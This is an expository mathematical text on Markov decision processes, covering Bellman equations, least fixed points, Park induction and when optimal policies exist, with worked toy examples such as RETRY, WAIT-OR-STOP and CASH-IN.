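This is dynamic programming, which means solving each repeated subproblem once and reusing the answer. Apart from notation, the formula is the one Bellman wrote in 1957 for the failing machine. If the process in the example has ten states, the five steps need at most 50 numbers instead of 341. Merging also shows that some optimal policy for $n$ steps uses only the current state and the number of steps left, although the theorem allowed policies to use the whole history.

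Merging nodes with the same state and number of steps left relies on the goal being an expected total. Rewards already collected then add the same amount to every way of continuing, so they can't affect which way is best. If the goal is instead to minimise the chance of spending 4 or more, two such nodes may need different actions when more money was spent on the way to one than to the other. We can still roll back the full tree by giving each leaf the value 1 if its history cost at least 4 and 0 otherwise, but to merge nodes we must add the amount spent so far to the state.

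In some settings, strategies have to use the past, but there are too many complete histories to handle. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021) studies games between a leader and a follower, and gives the players a set of memory states that store part of the history. The strategies ignore the past if there is only one memory state, and can depend on all of it if there is one for each history.

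### Folding back in decision analysis

Business analysts used such trees for one-off decisions, usually drawing them by hand. J. F. Magee published two articles about decision trees in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1964, one on capital investment. INFORMS's *Brief Biography* of Magee lists both articles and a 1961 paper that treats customer behaviour as a Markov process.

The standard name for rolling back in decision analysis is "averaging out and folding back", which comes from Howard Raiffa's 1968 book *Decision Analysis*, the first on the subject. The analyst works back from the leaves to the root, averaging at each chance node and keeping the best option at each choice node. In a later memoir, *Decision Analysis: A Personal Account of How It Got Started and Evolved*, Raiffa credits Ronald Howard, of the mail-order catalogue problem, with the first published paper to refer to decision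 analysis, in 1966.

By 1977 the method was routine enough to appear in the *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown and colleagues, 1977), which the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored. The handbook starts with ordinary folding back, then turns to a variant that replaces the average at each chance node with a certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that a person considers just as good or bad as the gamble.

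Replacing the average can change the decision. In RETRY with the deadline and two steps left, a try costs 1 and then leads to a further cost of 0 or 3 with equal probability. The further cost averages 1.5, so trying has an expected cost of 2.5, which is better than paying 3. A cautious person might consider the gamble as bad as a certain cost of 2.2. Trying then comes to 3.2, so this person pays at once. The value at the root is no longer an expected total, but the calculation follows the same order.

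### Expectimax search

In artificial intelligence, rolling back a tree to choose a program's next move is called expectimax search. The course notes *Sequences of Rewards* introduce it as a relative of minimax search, which programs use for two-player games such as chess. Minimax alternates between levels where the program picks its best move and levels where the opponent picks the move that is worst for the program. Expectimax replaces the opponent's levels with chance nodes.

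The notes work through a small example in which rewards can be negative and the aim is to maximise. At the root the program picks A or B. Action A earns 6 or 2 with equal probability, so its value is 4. Action B has two outcomes:

- With probability 0.8 it earns 7, followed by a forced loss of 2, for a total of 5.
- With probability 0.2 it loses 5, but the program then picks between rewards of 10 and 4. It takes the 10, for a total of 5.

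B is therefore worth 5, and the program picks it. If the program were later going to take the 4 instead of the 10, B would be worth only 3.8, and A would be the better first move. So the program must work out what it would do after B before it can compare A with B.

A program can seldom search to the end of a game, so the usual compromise is what Busatto-Gaston and colleagues call the receding horizon approach. From the current state, the program looks for the best plan over the next $H$ steps, takes only the first action of that plan, and then starts again from the next state. It can use the cut tree to choose this action because, as they show, the tree has the same best first actions as the MDP.

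Because the game goes on after the cut, the program must estimate how good the position at each leaf is. In their Pac-Man program, the estimate depends on where Pac-Man is relative to the food and the ghosts. A bad estimate can mislead a shallow search. Suppose a program plays RETRY without a deadline but estimates the remaining cost at every unfinished leaf as 6. If it searches to depth 1, it pays 3 immediately. If it searches to depth 2, it tries on every visit and spends 2 on average.

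Merging helps little in a game like Pac-Man, where even a small grid has about $10^{16}$ reachable states. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues' program looked 10 steps ahead but built at most 100 nodes for each move, a tiny part of the full tree, and used random sampling to estimate the rest.

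## Defining the value as the least solution of an equation

Rolling back gives one value for each number of steps, and the expected total then appears as a limit. The third definition skips the sequence. If a process has no deadline, the number of steps left is infinite both before and after any given step, so looking one step further ahead shouldn't change the value. Dropping the step counter from the formula for $v_k(s)$ leaves an equation with the same unknown function on both sides:

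$$v(s) = \min_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v(s') \Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the minimal expected reward. The equation for the maximal expected reward has a maximum in place of the minimum. Each state has one unknown, which can take any value from 0 to infinity.

### The Bellman operator

The right-hand side makes sense even for a function $v$ that doesn't solve the equation. It turns any guess at the values of all states into a new guess, by looking one step ahead and using the old guess for everything after that. This map is the Bellman operator, and we write $\Phi_{\min}$ and $\Phi_{\max}$ for its two versions:

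$$(\Phi_{\min} v)(s) = \min_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v(s') \Big],$$

and likewise for $\Phi_{\max}$. A function that the operator leaves unchanged is a fixed point, so the solutions of the Bellman equation are exactly the fixed points of the operator. Batz and colleagues, whose rewards sit on states, write $\mathrm{rew}(s)$ in front of the minimum instead of a reward inside it.

For RETRY, the minimum version consists of two equations:

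$$v(\textit{done}) = v(\textit{done}), \qquad v(\textit{start}) = \min\big\{\,3 + v(\textit{done}),\ \ 1 + \tfrac12 v(\textit{done}) + \tfrac12 v(\textit{start})\,\big\}.$$

Any number satisfies the first equation. Suppose $v(\textit{done}) = c$ for some finite $c$. If trying attains the minimum in the second equation, then $v(\textit{start}) = 2 + c$, which is below the $3 + c$ for paying. Paying can't attain the minimum, because at $v(\textit{start}) = 3 + c$ a try would cost only $2.5 + c$. So there is a solution for every $c$, with *start* always worth 2 more than *done*. The least solution has $c = 0$, which gives the correct values of 0 for *done* and 2 for *start*.

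In the maximum version, paying gives the maximum, $v(\textit{start}) = 3 + c$. Infinity is also a solution, since half of infinity is still infinity. The correct solution is again the least one, which assigns 0 to *done* and 3 to *start*.

Setting the value of the final state to 0 by hand does not always remove the need for the word "least". It does in the minimum version of RETRY, where 2 is then the only solution, but it fails whenever a process can repeat a cycle with zero reward before it ends.

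### WAIT-OR-STOP

WAIT-OR-STOP has one active state, *open*, and a final state, *done*. In *open*, the action *wait* gives reward 0 and leaves the process in *open*, while the action *stop* gives reward 1 and leads to *done*. A run that eventually stops has total reward 1, and a run that waits forever has total reward 0. The maximal expected reward is therefore 1 and the minimal is 0.

Now set $v(\textit{done}) = 0$ and write $v$ for the value of *open*.

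| | Equation | Solutions | Least solution | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $v = \max(v, 1)$ | every $v \ge 1$, and infinity | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | $v = \min(v, 1)$ | every $v$ from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The number 5 solves the maximum equation because, if *open* is worth 5, waiting leads to a state worth 5. At each step, the 5 is justified only by the same 5 one step later, and no run ever collects it. The same is true of the solution 1/2 of the minimum equation. Taking the least solution removes every part of the value that the process can postpone forever.

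Other solutions can also be meaningful. In the minimum equation, the greatest solution is 1, which is the lowest expected total among policies that stop with probability 1. This is the relevant value when the process must stop, but it isn't the infimum over all policies.

WAIT-OR-STOP also shows that choosing a maximising action in every state can produce a bad policy, even when all the values are right. At the correct maximum, $v = 1$, both actions attain the maximum, because stopping gives 1 and waiting leads back to a state worth 1. But the policy that always waits earns 0. When minimising, however, choosing an action in each state that attains the minimum, computed from the least solution, always gives an optimal memoryless policy. In WAIT-OR-STOP, that solution is $v = 0$, and only waiting attains the minimum.

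Batz and colleagues express the probability of ever reaching a set of target states as an expected reward. Entering a target earns 1, and the process then moves to an extra state where it earns nothing more. A run's total reward is 1 if it reaches a target and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is the probability of reaching a target. In WAIT-OR-STOP, the two values are the highest and lowest probabilities of ever stopping.

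### Comparing value functions

A value function assigns a number to every state. "Least" refers to the pointwise order on these functions, in which $v \le w$ means that $v(s) \le w(s)$ for every state $s$. With two states, for example, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12) \le (\tfrac12, \tfrac34)$, but $(\tfrac13, 1)$ is not comparable to either, because its first entry is smaller and its second is larger.

A least solution is a solution that lies below every other solution in all states. Its existence needs proof, because some systems of equations have none. For example, the equations $x = 1 - y$ and $y = 1 - x$ have the solutions $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ but no non-negative solution below both. Two separate copies of WAIT-OR-STOP also have incomparable solutions, such as $(\tfrac12, 0)$ and $(0, \tfrac12)$ for the minimum, but there $(0, 0)$ is the least solution.

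Value functions form a complete lattice, meaning that any set of them, even an infinite one, has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. We find these bounds by taking the supremum or infimum separately in each state. This property requires allowing infinity as a value, since the constant functions 1, 2, 3, … have no upper bound among finite-valued functions.

The second fact is that $\Phi$ is monotone, meaning that if $v \le w$, then $\Phi(v) \le \Phi(w)$. Raising the guessed values of some next states can't lower their average, because the probabilities are non-negative. Adding the reward and then taking the minimum or maximum over actions also preserves the order. The equations $x = 1 - y$ and $y = 1 - x$ lack this property, since raising $y$ lowers $x$.

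### The Knaster–Tarski theorem

According to the Knaster–Tarski theorem, every monotone map on a complete lattice has a least fixed point. The proof is short.

Let $D$ be the set of functions $d$ with $\Phi(d) \le d$, meaning that the operator doesn't raise $d$ in any state. $D$ isn't empty, because it contains the function that is infinite everywhere. Let $m$ be the greatest lower bound of $D$.

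1. For every $d$ in $D$ we have $m \le d$, so $\Phi(m) \le \Phi(d) \le d$ by monotonicity. Thus $\Phi(m)$ is also a lower bound of $D$. Since $m$ is the greatest one, $\Phi(m) \le m$.
2. Applying $\Phi$ to both sides gives $\Phi(\Phi(m)) \le \Phi(m)$, so $\Phi(m)$ belongs to $D$. As $m$ lies below everything in $D$, we get $m \le \Phi(m)$.
3. The two inequalities together give $\Phi(m) = m$. Every fixed point belongs to $D$, so $m$ lies below all of them.

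In WAIT-OR-STOP with *done* at 0, the inequality for the maximum, $\max(v,1) \le v$, holds exactly when $v \ge 1$, so the greatest lower bound of its solutions is 1. The inequality for the minimum, $\min(v,1) \le v$, holds for every $v$, so the greatest lower bound is 0.

The theorem guarantees that the least solution exists, whatever the number of states. It doesn't give a way to compute that solution, because the proof obtains it by taking a bound over a huge set of functions.

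### Continuity and iteration from zero

A slightly stronger property than monotonicity gives a procedure. The operator is continuous if, for every increasing sequence $v_0 \le v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots$ of value functions,

$$\Phi\big(\sup_n v_n\big) = \sup_n \Phi(v_n).$$

Both Bellman operators are continuous under the report's conventions, which means that taking the limit and then looking one step ahead gives the same result as looking one step ahead at every stage and then taking the limit. An average over finitely many next states passes to the limit term by term, and a maximum over actions can be exchanged with a supremum. For the minimum, the argument requires finitely many actions, because one of them must then attain the minimum at infinitely many stages, and the limit of the values for that action is the limit of the minima.

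Kleene's fixed-point theorem applies to continuous operators. Start from the function 0, which is the smallest value function, and apply $\Phi$ over and over. Since $0 \le \Phi(0)$, monotonicity gives

$$0 \le \Phi(0) \le \Phi^2(0) \le \Phi^3(0) \le \dots,$$

and the theorem identifies the supremum of this sequence with the least fixed point. To see that the supremum is a fixed point, apply $\Phi$ to it. By continuity the result is the supremum of $\Phi(0), \Phi^2(0), \dots$, which is the same number in each state. To see that it is the least one, take any fixed point $w$. From $0 \le w$ it follows that $\Phi^n(0) \le \Phi^n(w) = w$ for every $n$, so the supremum can't exceed $w$ either.

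With rewards on actions, $\Phi^n(0)$ is the value we get by rolling back a tree of depth $n$. For RETRY, the iterates at *start* are therefore the minima and maxima already computed for each depth. We start from zero because an unfinished run should contribute only what it has already collected. In WAIT-OR-STOP, the iteration for the maximum reaches 1 after one application of $\Phi$ if it starts at 0, but stays at 5 if it starts there.

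Every function in the sequence is a lower bound on the least fixed point, but in general the iterates alone don't show how far below it they are.

### Park induction

Upper bounds are easier in one respect, because a single application of the operator can be enough to confirm one. Park induction is the following rule for a monotone operator:

$$\text{if } \Phi(d) \le d, \text{ then the least fixed point of } \Phi \text{ is at most } d.$$

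The rule needs no further proof, since the least fixed point is the greatest lower bound of all such $d$. To use the rule, one guesses a value for every state, applies the operator once, and checks that no value has increased.

In RETRY, if we guess 2 for *start* and 0 for *done*, trying gives $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 2$ and paying gives 3, so the new minimum is 2. Because the guess hasn't risen, the least fixed point is at most 2. For the maximum, the guess 3 gives $\max(3,\ 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3) = 3$, which shows that 3 is an upper bound without the earlier argument about every possible policy.

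A guess doesn't have to be exact. With 2.5 for *start*, the new minimum is 2.25, which is lower, so 2.5 is a valid though looser bound. With 1.9, the new minimum is 1.95, so the check fails. However, a failed check doesn't prove that the guess is too low. If we guess 2 for *start* and 5 for *done*, every state's value is at least as high as it should be, but one application raises *start* from 2 to 4.5 because the guess for *done* is higher than necessary. The guesses for different states have to be consistent with each other. Proving programs correct involves the same difficulty, because a loop invariant is a property that must hold again after each pass through a loop. Batz and colleagues point out that the rule for loops in Hoare logic, the classic system for such proofs, follows entirely from Park induction.

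The analogous rule for lower bounds fails, since a guess that the operator doesn't lower can still exceed the correct value. In WAIT-OR-STOP, the operator maps the guess 5 to $\max(5, 1) = 5$, but the correct value is 1.

Park induction is most useful when there are infinitely many states. Batz and colleagues use a running example of this kind, which we call SKIP-OR-TOSS and write with the rewards on actions. The active states are the positions 0, 1, 2, and so on. At position $i$, *skip* costs a fixed fee $r$ and leads to position $i+1$. *Toss* flips a fair coin: on heads the process ends at a cost of $i+1$, and on tails it moves on to position $i+1$ for free. With the final state at 0, the minimum equation is

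$$v(i) = \min\big\{\, r + v(i+1),\ \ \tfrac12 (i+1) + \tfrac12 v(i+1) \,\big\}.$$

If $v(i) = i + 2$, then tossing gives $\tfrac12(i+1) + \tfrac12(i+3) = i+2$, and skipping gives $r + i + 3$, which is more. So $v$ solves the equation at every position. The minimal expected cost is the least solution, so from position $i$ it is at most $i+2$.

If the fee is positive, this bound is exact. Always tossing costs $i+2$ on average, skipping adds a fee and increases the eventual payment, and skipping forever costs an infinite amount. Even a fee of a millionth gives a minimum of 2 from position 0. If the fee is zero, skipping forever costs nothing, so the minimum is 0. The function $i+2$ solves the equation in both cases, but it is the least solution only when the fee is positive.

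### The theorem for infinite rewards

The fixed-point theorems deal with solutions of equations. Batz and colleagues connect these solutions with the definition by policies by proving their Theorem 3. It assumes the default conventions (countably many states, finite branching, and non-negative rewards that may be infinite) and a single finite set of actions for the whole MDP.

At every state $s$, the least fixed point of the minimum operator equals the minimal expected reward from $s$, and the least fixed point of the maximum operator equals the maximal expected reward. These rewards are the infimum and supremum over all deterministic policies, including those that depend on the whole history. The theorem doesn't assume that the process ends, that the rewards have a common bound, or that any policy has a finite expected total. The proof for the minimum takes more work than the proof for the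 maximum, which follows quickly from Kleene's theorem and rolling back.

Results of this kind go back to the 1960s. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (2024), a commentary on an article of the same name by the statistician David Blackwell, states two results for countably many actions. With discounting, the optimal return is the only bounded solution of its equation, so there is no need to specify the least one. The optimal return is the smallest non-negative solution when rewards are non-negative and there is no discounting.

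The closest earlier theorems for infinitely many states are in Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes*, which treats total rewards in two classes of model. Section 7.2 covers positive bounded models, where the aim is to maximise. With non-negative rewards, this corresponds to the maximum operator. Section 7.3 covers negative models, where every reward is zero or below, so maximising reward amounts to minimising cost. The optimal value there is the greatest non-positive solution, and changing every sign turns this into the least non-negative solution. Theorem 7.2.3a therefore corresponds to the maximum and Theorem 7.3.3a to the minimum. Batz and colleagues match the two classes this way in their introduction, but swap the theorem numbers in the section with their own theorem.

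Both of Puterman's classes exclude infinite rewards and infinite expected totals, and Theorem 3 removes these restrictions. In SKIP-OR-TOSS, the maximal expected reward is infinite even though every reward can be finite. In the maximum equation, skipping gives $v(i) \ge v(i+1)$ and tossing gives $v(i) \ge \tfrac12(i+1)$. Applying the first inequality from position 0 to position $j$ and then the second gives $v(0) \ge \tfrac12(j+1)$ for every $j$. No finite number satisfies this, so every solution is infinite at position 0, and the same argument works from any other position.

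Checking case by case that the expected totals are finite, so that the older theorems apply, would be circular for a method meant to find the expected totals of programs. Batz and colleagues observe that proving the new technique sound would first require a sound technique for analysing the program.

A single infinite reward can also mark an outcome that must never happen. Suppose paying in RETRY has infinite reward. With *done* at 0, the minimum equation becomes $v = \min(\infty,\ 1 + \tfrac12 v)$, which has the solutions 2 and infinity. The least solution, 2, is the expected total from always trying. The maximum is infinite, since any policy with a positive probability of paying has an infinite expected total.

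### Objectives that need another operator

The Bellman operator for total rewards adds up everything a run collects. Other quantities need a different operator, even in Markov chains, where there are no choices to make. *Initial Algebra Correspondence under Reachability Conditions* (2025) compares total expected rewards in Markov chains with partial expected rewards, which count only the runs that reach a goal. Suppose a step earns 4, and then a fair coin toss sends the process either to the goal or to a dead end where it loops without earning more. The total expected reward is 4 and the partial expected reward is 2. An equation for the partial reward must include the probability of reaching the goal, because only that share of the 4 counts. The operator therefore works on pairs, with a probability of reaching the goal and a partial reward for each state. It is continuous, so iteration from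 zero converges to its least fixed point, which contains both quantities. If the process reaches the goal with probability 1, the partial and total rewards are equal.

For some goals, the value is the greatest solution. Suppose the goal in WAIT-OR-STOP is to maximise the probability of never stopping. Stopping is now worth 0 and waiting keeps the value, so the equation is $v = \max(v, 0)$, and every probability from 0 to 1 solves it. The correct value is 1, since always waiting is allowed. This is a safety objective, which requires the process to stay within a given set of states forever. The value of a safety objective is the greatest fixed point of an operator that assigns 0 to all states outside the set.

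For a parity objective, the value is in general neither the least nor the greatest solution of its equation. Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026) study this objective in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*. Two players, Even and Odd, each choose the actions in some of the states, and chance determines the moves that follow. Each state has a whole-number priority. Even wins a run if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and Odd wins otherwise. The value of a state is the probability that Even wins when both play optimally, and it is a fixed point of the operator that takes the maximum in Even's states and the minimum in Odd's.

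An example with two states shows why. One has priority 0, the other has priority 1, and each leads only to itself. Even wins from the first with probability 1 and from the second with probability 0, so the correct values are $(1, 0)$. The equations are $v_0 = v_0$ and $v_1 = v_1$, which every pair of probabilities solves. The least solution is $(0,0)$ and the greatest is $(1,1)$, so neither is correct. The operator compares each state only with its successors and does not use the priorities, which alone decide who wins. Phalakarn and Hasuo's algorithm therefore combines one-step updates with a separate computation of the states from which a player can win with probability 1.

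## What changes when the tree is infinite

For RETRY, the minima of the trees cut at depth $n$ rose to the correct value of 2 as $n$ grew. We now ask whether this limit is always correct, whether some policy attains the value, and whether a policy has to remember the past to get close to it. All three answers differ between maxima and minima.

### Letting the depth grow

Write $V^n_\sigma(s)$ for the expected reward that policy $\sigma$ collects in its first $n$ steps from state $s$, and $V_\sigma(s)$ for its expected total. As $n$ grows, $V^n_\sigma(s)$ increases to $V_\sigma(s)$, and rolling back the tree of depth $n$ gives the best $V^n_\sigma(s)$ over all policies. For the maximum, the limit of these values is

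$$\sup_n \sup_\sigma V^n_\sigma(s) = \sup_\sigma \sup_n V^n_\sigma(s) = \sup_\sigma V_\sigma(s).$$

The first two expressions are equal because each is the least upper bound of the same set of numbers, one for each combination of policy and depth. So the limit gives the correct maximum, however many actions there are.

For the minimum, we have to exchange a supremum over depths with an infimum over policies, and in general only one inequality holds:

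$$\sup_n \inf_\sigma V^n_\sigma(s) \le \inf_\sigma \sup_n V^n_\sigma(s).$$

The left side could be smaller because a different policy may be best at each depth. Each of these policies might postpone its negative rewards until just after that depth, while no single policy postpones them forever.

Finite branching rules this out. Batz and colleagues prove it by building a policy from the least fixed point $m$ of $\Phi_{\min}$, which by Kleene's theorem is the limit of the finite-depth minima. In each state, the policy $\sigma$ takes an action that attains the minimum in $\Phi_{\min}(m)$, which exists because there are only finitely many actions. Fixing this memoryless policy gives a Markov chain, whose Bellman operator we denote by $\Phi_\sigma$.

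1. Since $\sigma$ always takes a minimising action, $\Phi_\sigma(m) = \Phi_{\min}(m) = m$.
2. By Park induction, the least fixed point of $\Phi_\sigma$ is at most $m$.
3. With a single action in each state there is no optimum to exchange with the limit, so the least fixed point of $\Phi_\sigma$ is $V_\sigma$. Hence $V_\sigma \le m$.
4. The inequality above says that $m$ is at most the infimum over all policies, which in turn is at most $V_\sigma$.

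Together these steps give $V_\sigma \le m \le \inf_\tau V_\tau \le V_\sigma$, so all these values are equal. In SKIP-OR-TOSS with a positive fee, for example, $m(i) = i+2$ and only tossing attains the minimum, so the construction yields the policy that always tosses.

### Costs postponed past every depth

A process we call COUNTDOWN has infinitely many actions in its first state, *start*, where the decision-maker picks a whole number $n \ge 1$ and receives no reward. The process then passes through the waiting states $n, n-1, \dots, 1$, gives a reward of 1 when it leaves state 1, and ends. The total reward is exactly 1 under every policy, so the minimal expected reward is 1.

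Now cut the tree at depth $k$. A policy that picks $n = k$ has not paid yet, so the minimum at *start* is 0 for every finite depth. Iterating the Bellman operator from zero, with an infimum in place of the minimum, gives these values:

| Applications of the operator | *start* | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
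| Limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit, then once more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the limit, every waiting state is worth 1 but *start* is still worth 0. This doesn't satisfy the Bellman equation, which gives *start* a value of 1. Applying the Bellman update once more raises *start* to 1, and further updates change nothing.

The failure depends on all the numbers being available at once. Suppose the decision-maker instead builds the number step by step, choosing each time between adding 1 and beginning the countdown. The minimum at every finite depth is still 0. But a policy can now keep adding 1 forever and never incur the cost, so the true minimum is also 0 and the limit is correct. Having infinitely many possible next states after an action would not by itself make the limit wrong, because the monotone convergence theorem allows the limit and the average to be exchanged.

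Strauch (1966), in *Negative dynamic programming*, introduced a general model for minimising costs, written as negative rewards, in which a state may have infinitely many actions. He proved that the optimal value still satisfies its Bellman equation. Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*, prove that the optimal value is also the equation's least solution in terms of costs. One of their examples contains such a countdown. So the average over runs and the least solution still agree in COUNTDOWN, and only the limit of the finite trees is wrong.

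The proof also builds a policy from the least solution $m$. An infimum over infinitely many actions may not be attained, so the policy can't always choose a minimising action. Instead, it chooses an action whose value is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the infimum at the first step, $\varepsilon/4$ at the second, $\varepsilon/8$ at the third, and so on. After $n$ steps, the expected cost so far plus the expected value of $m$ at the current state is at most $m(s_0) + \varepsilon$. Since $m$ is never negative, the expected cost so far is also at most $m(s_0) + \varepsilon$, and so is the expected total cost. The tolerance shrinks with time, so the policy may depend on the number of steps taken.

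The iteration can also need more than one step after the limit. Put a second countdown in front of the first, where one picks $n$, waits $n$ steps for free, and then arrives at the old *start*. The old *start* reaches the value 1 only after the first limit and one more application. The new waiting states then receive their correct values one by one, and the new starting state needs a second limit and a further application. According to Maitra and Sudderth, Strauch had an example with countably many states and actions in which the iteration finishes one step after the first limit. They add that generalising this example can make the iteration as long as any countable ordinal (ordinals continue the count past the finite numbers), so no fixed number of steps is enough for all countable problems.

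### When a policy attains the value

The proof with the least fixed point already gives a policy that minimizes expected reward. This policy is memoryless and optimal from every starting state, which Batz and colleagues state as a separate theorem. The theorem requires finitely many actions. If action $n$ gives reward $1/n$ and ends the process, for every $n \geq 1$, the infimum is 0 but no policy attains it.

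When the tree is infinite, an optimal policy may not exist, even with only two actions. In a process we call LATER-IS-BETTER, the decision-maker passes through stages 1, 2, 3 and so on. Stopping at stage $i$ gives reward $i/(i+1)$ and ends the process, while continuing gives reward 0 and leads to the next stage. The stopping rewards increase towards 1, so the supremum of the expected reward is 1 from every stage. No policy attains it, because a run that stops earns less than 1 and a run that never stops earns 0. A randomised policy averages over such runs, so its expected reward is also less than 1.

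The Bellman equation at stage $i$ is

$$v(i) = \max\big\{\tfrac{i}{i+1},\ v(i+1)\big\},$$

and its least solution is 1 at every stage. Going on attains the maximum and stopping doesn't, so going on is never a mistake at any single stage. But a policy that goes on forever earns 0. In WAIT-OR-STOP, the two actions were tied, and breaking the tie in favour of stopping gave an optimal policy. Here there is no tie to break.

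The proof for minima fails for maxima. Let $\sigma$ take maximising actions according to the least fixed point $m$ of $\Phi_{\max}$. Then $\Phi_\sigma(m) = m$ as before, and Park induction again gives $V_\sigma \le m$. An upper bound is enough to show that a policy minimises expected cost, but to show that $\sigma$ maximises expected reward we would need $V_\sigma \ge m$, and the corresponding rule for lower bounds is false.

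### Thrifty and equalising policies

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, used two conditions, called thrifty and equalising, to describe which policies are optimal. In our setting, let $V$ be the maximal expected reward, and suppose that it is finite at the starting state $s_0$. For a policy $\sigma$, let $R_n$ be the reward collected in the first $n$ steps and $s_n$ the state after them. Consider

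$$A_n = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[R_n + V(s_n)\big],$$

the expected reward so far plus the most that the policy could still earn on average. At the start, $A_0 = V(s_0)$. By the Bellman equation $A_n$ never rises, and it falls whenever the policy has a positive probability of taking an action that doesn't attain the maximum.

A policy is thrifty if $A_n$ never falls. It is equalising if $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[V(s_n)]$ tends to 0, which means that in the long run nothing of value is left uncollected. Since $V_\sigma(s_0)$ is the limit of $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[R_n] = A_n - \mathbb{E}_\sigma[V(s_n)]$, we get

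$$V(s_0) - V_\sigma(s_0) = \big(V(s_0) - \lim_n A_n\big) + \lim_n \mathbb{E}_\sigma[V(s_n)].$$

Both terms on the right are at least 0, so a policy is optimal exactly when it is thrifty and equalising.

| Process and its maximum | Policy | Lost through poor actions | Never collected | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETRY, 3 | always try | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| WAIT-OR-STOP, 1 | always wait | 0 | 1 | 1 |
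| LATER-IS-BETTER, 1 | stop at stage $i$ | $1/(i+1)$ | 0 | $1/(i+1)$ |
| LATER-IS-BETTER, 1 | never stop | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In RETRY, a try is worth $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 2.5$ when the state is worth 3, so each try loses 0.5. "Always try" makes two tries on average, which accounts for the shortfall of 1.

A policy can fail to be equalising even if the process is certain to end. In QUIT-OR-DOUBLE, the stages are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Quitting at stage $i$ pays $2^i - 1$. Doubling means tossing a fair coin, which leads to stage $i+1$ on heads and ends the process with nothing on tails. A player at stage $i$ who doubles up to stage $k$ and then quits earns on average

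$$\frac{2^k - 1}{2^{k-i}} = 2^i - 2^{i-k}.$$

This approaches $2^i$ as $k$ grows. By Park induction, $2^i$ is also an upper bound, since $\max\{2^i - 1,\ \tfrac12 \cdot 2^{i+1}\} = 2^i$. Doubling is therefore thrifty at every stage, but a player who always doubles is certain to end with nothing. After $n$ tosses the player is still in the game with probability $2^{-n}$, at a stage worth $2^{i+n}$, so the expected value of the current state is $2^i$ for every $n$.

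When we minimise costs, a thrifty policy is optimal. $A_n$ can't fall below $V(s_0)$, and a thrifty policy keeps it there, so the policy's expected total is at most $V(s_0)$, which is the minimum. Other authors use "conserving" for thrifty, and Hordijk, in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, works with "nearly conserving" policies.

### Infinite maxima

If the maximum is infinite, the two conditions no longer help, because the equation they rely on would subtract infinity from infinity. SKIP-OR-TOSS is an example. We set its fee to zero and treat the payments as rewards, so skipping is free and a toss at position $i$ earns $i+1$ on heads.

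Suppose a policy starts at position 0, skips $k$ times to reach position $k$, and then always tosses. It earns $k+2$ on average. We can make this as large as we like by increasing $k$, but it is finite for every $k$, and skipping forever earns 0.

Even so, one memoryless policy earns infinity. It tosses only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and skips everywhere else. It reaches position $2^j$ with probability $1/2^j$, and there heads pays $2^j + 1$ with probability 1/2. This position contributes

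$$\frac{2^j + 1}{2^{j+1}} > \frac12$$

to the expected total, and there are infinitely many such positions. The same calculation works from any other starting position, beginning at the next power of two.

In other processes the maximum is infinite, but no deterministic policy achieves it. Batz and colleagues give an example much like LATER-IS-BETTER, except that the rewards grow without bound. If stopping at stage $i$ gives a reward of $i$, a deterministic policy either stops at some stage and gets a finite reward or never stops and gets 0. A randomised policy can stop at stage 2 with probability 1/2, at stage 4 with probability 1/4, at stage 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected total, which is therefore infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. So the rule that deterministic policies are enough whenever an optimum exists can fail for infinite totals,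 though it holds in the setting of Verscht and colleagues, who allow only lotteries over finitely many policies.

In all these examples except RETRY, the process can go on without earning anything. *Recursive Stochastic Games with Positive Rewards*, by Etessami, Wojtczak and Yannakakis, studies recursive programs in which every step earns something. These programs have infinitely many states because the stack of unfinished procedure calls can grow without limit. The paper proves that the finite-depth values converge to the true value, even if a second player tries to keep the total low. Both players also have optimal strategies that depend only on the current place in the program, not on the history or the stack. The paper notes that if steps may earn nothing, even near-optimal strategies may not exist. This can happen only when the value is infinite, since policies can always approach a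 finite supremum.

Positive rewards do not guarantee an optimal policy in an arbitrary MDP. If each attempt to double in QUIT-OR-DOUBLE also earns 1 and play starts at stage 1, every action earns at least 1. Quitting at stage $k$ then gives an expected total of $4 - 3/2^{k-1}$, and always doubling gives 2, so the supremum is 4 and no policy attains it. The guarantee of Etessami and colleagues also depends on the structure of their programs, where finitely many equations, one for each place in the program, determine all the values.

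### Whether memory helps

For minimizing expected reward under finite branching, a memoryless policy is optimal. Attaining the maximum value can require memory. In CASH-IN, for example, a player starts on rung 1 of a ladder. On rung $i$, the player can climb to rung $i+1$ for no reward or cash in for a reward of $2^i$. After the player cashes in, the game ends with probability 1/2; otherwise the player returns to rung 1.

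A deterministic memoryless policy cashes in on the same rung $k$ in every round. There are two rounds on average, so it earns $2^{k+1}$ in expectation. A policy that remembers the number of the round can cash in on rung $j$ in round $j$. It plays round $j$ with probability $1/2^{j-1}$ and earns $2^j$ there, so each round adds 2 to the expected total, which is therefore infinite. No deterministic memoryless policy attains an infinite expected total, but $2^{k+1}$ grows without bound as $k$ increases.

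If the maximum expected reward is finite, an optimal policy doesn't need memory. Orkin (1974), in *On Stationary Policies*, credits David Blackwell with the theorem that, for non-negative rewards and countably many states, if an optimal policy exists, then some stationary policy is optimal. CASH-IN shows that this can fail when the maximum is infinite.

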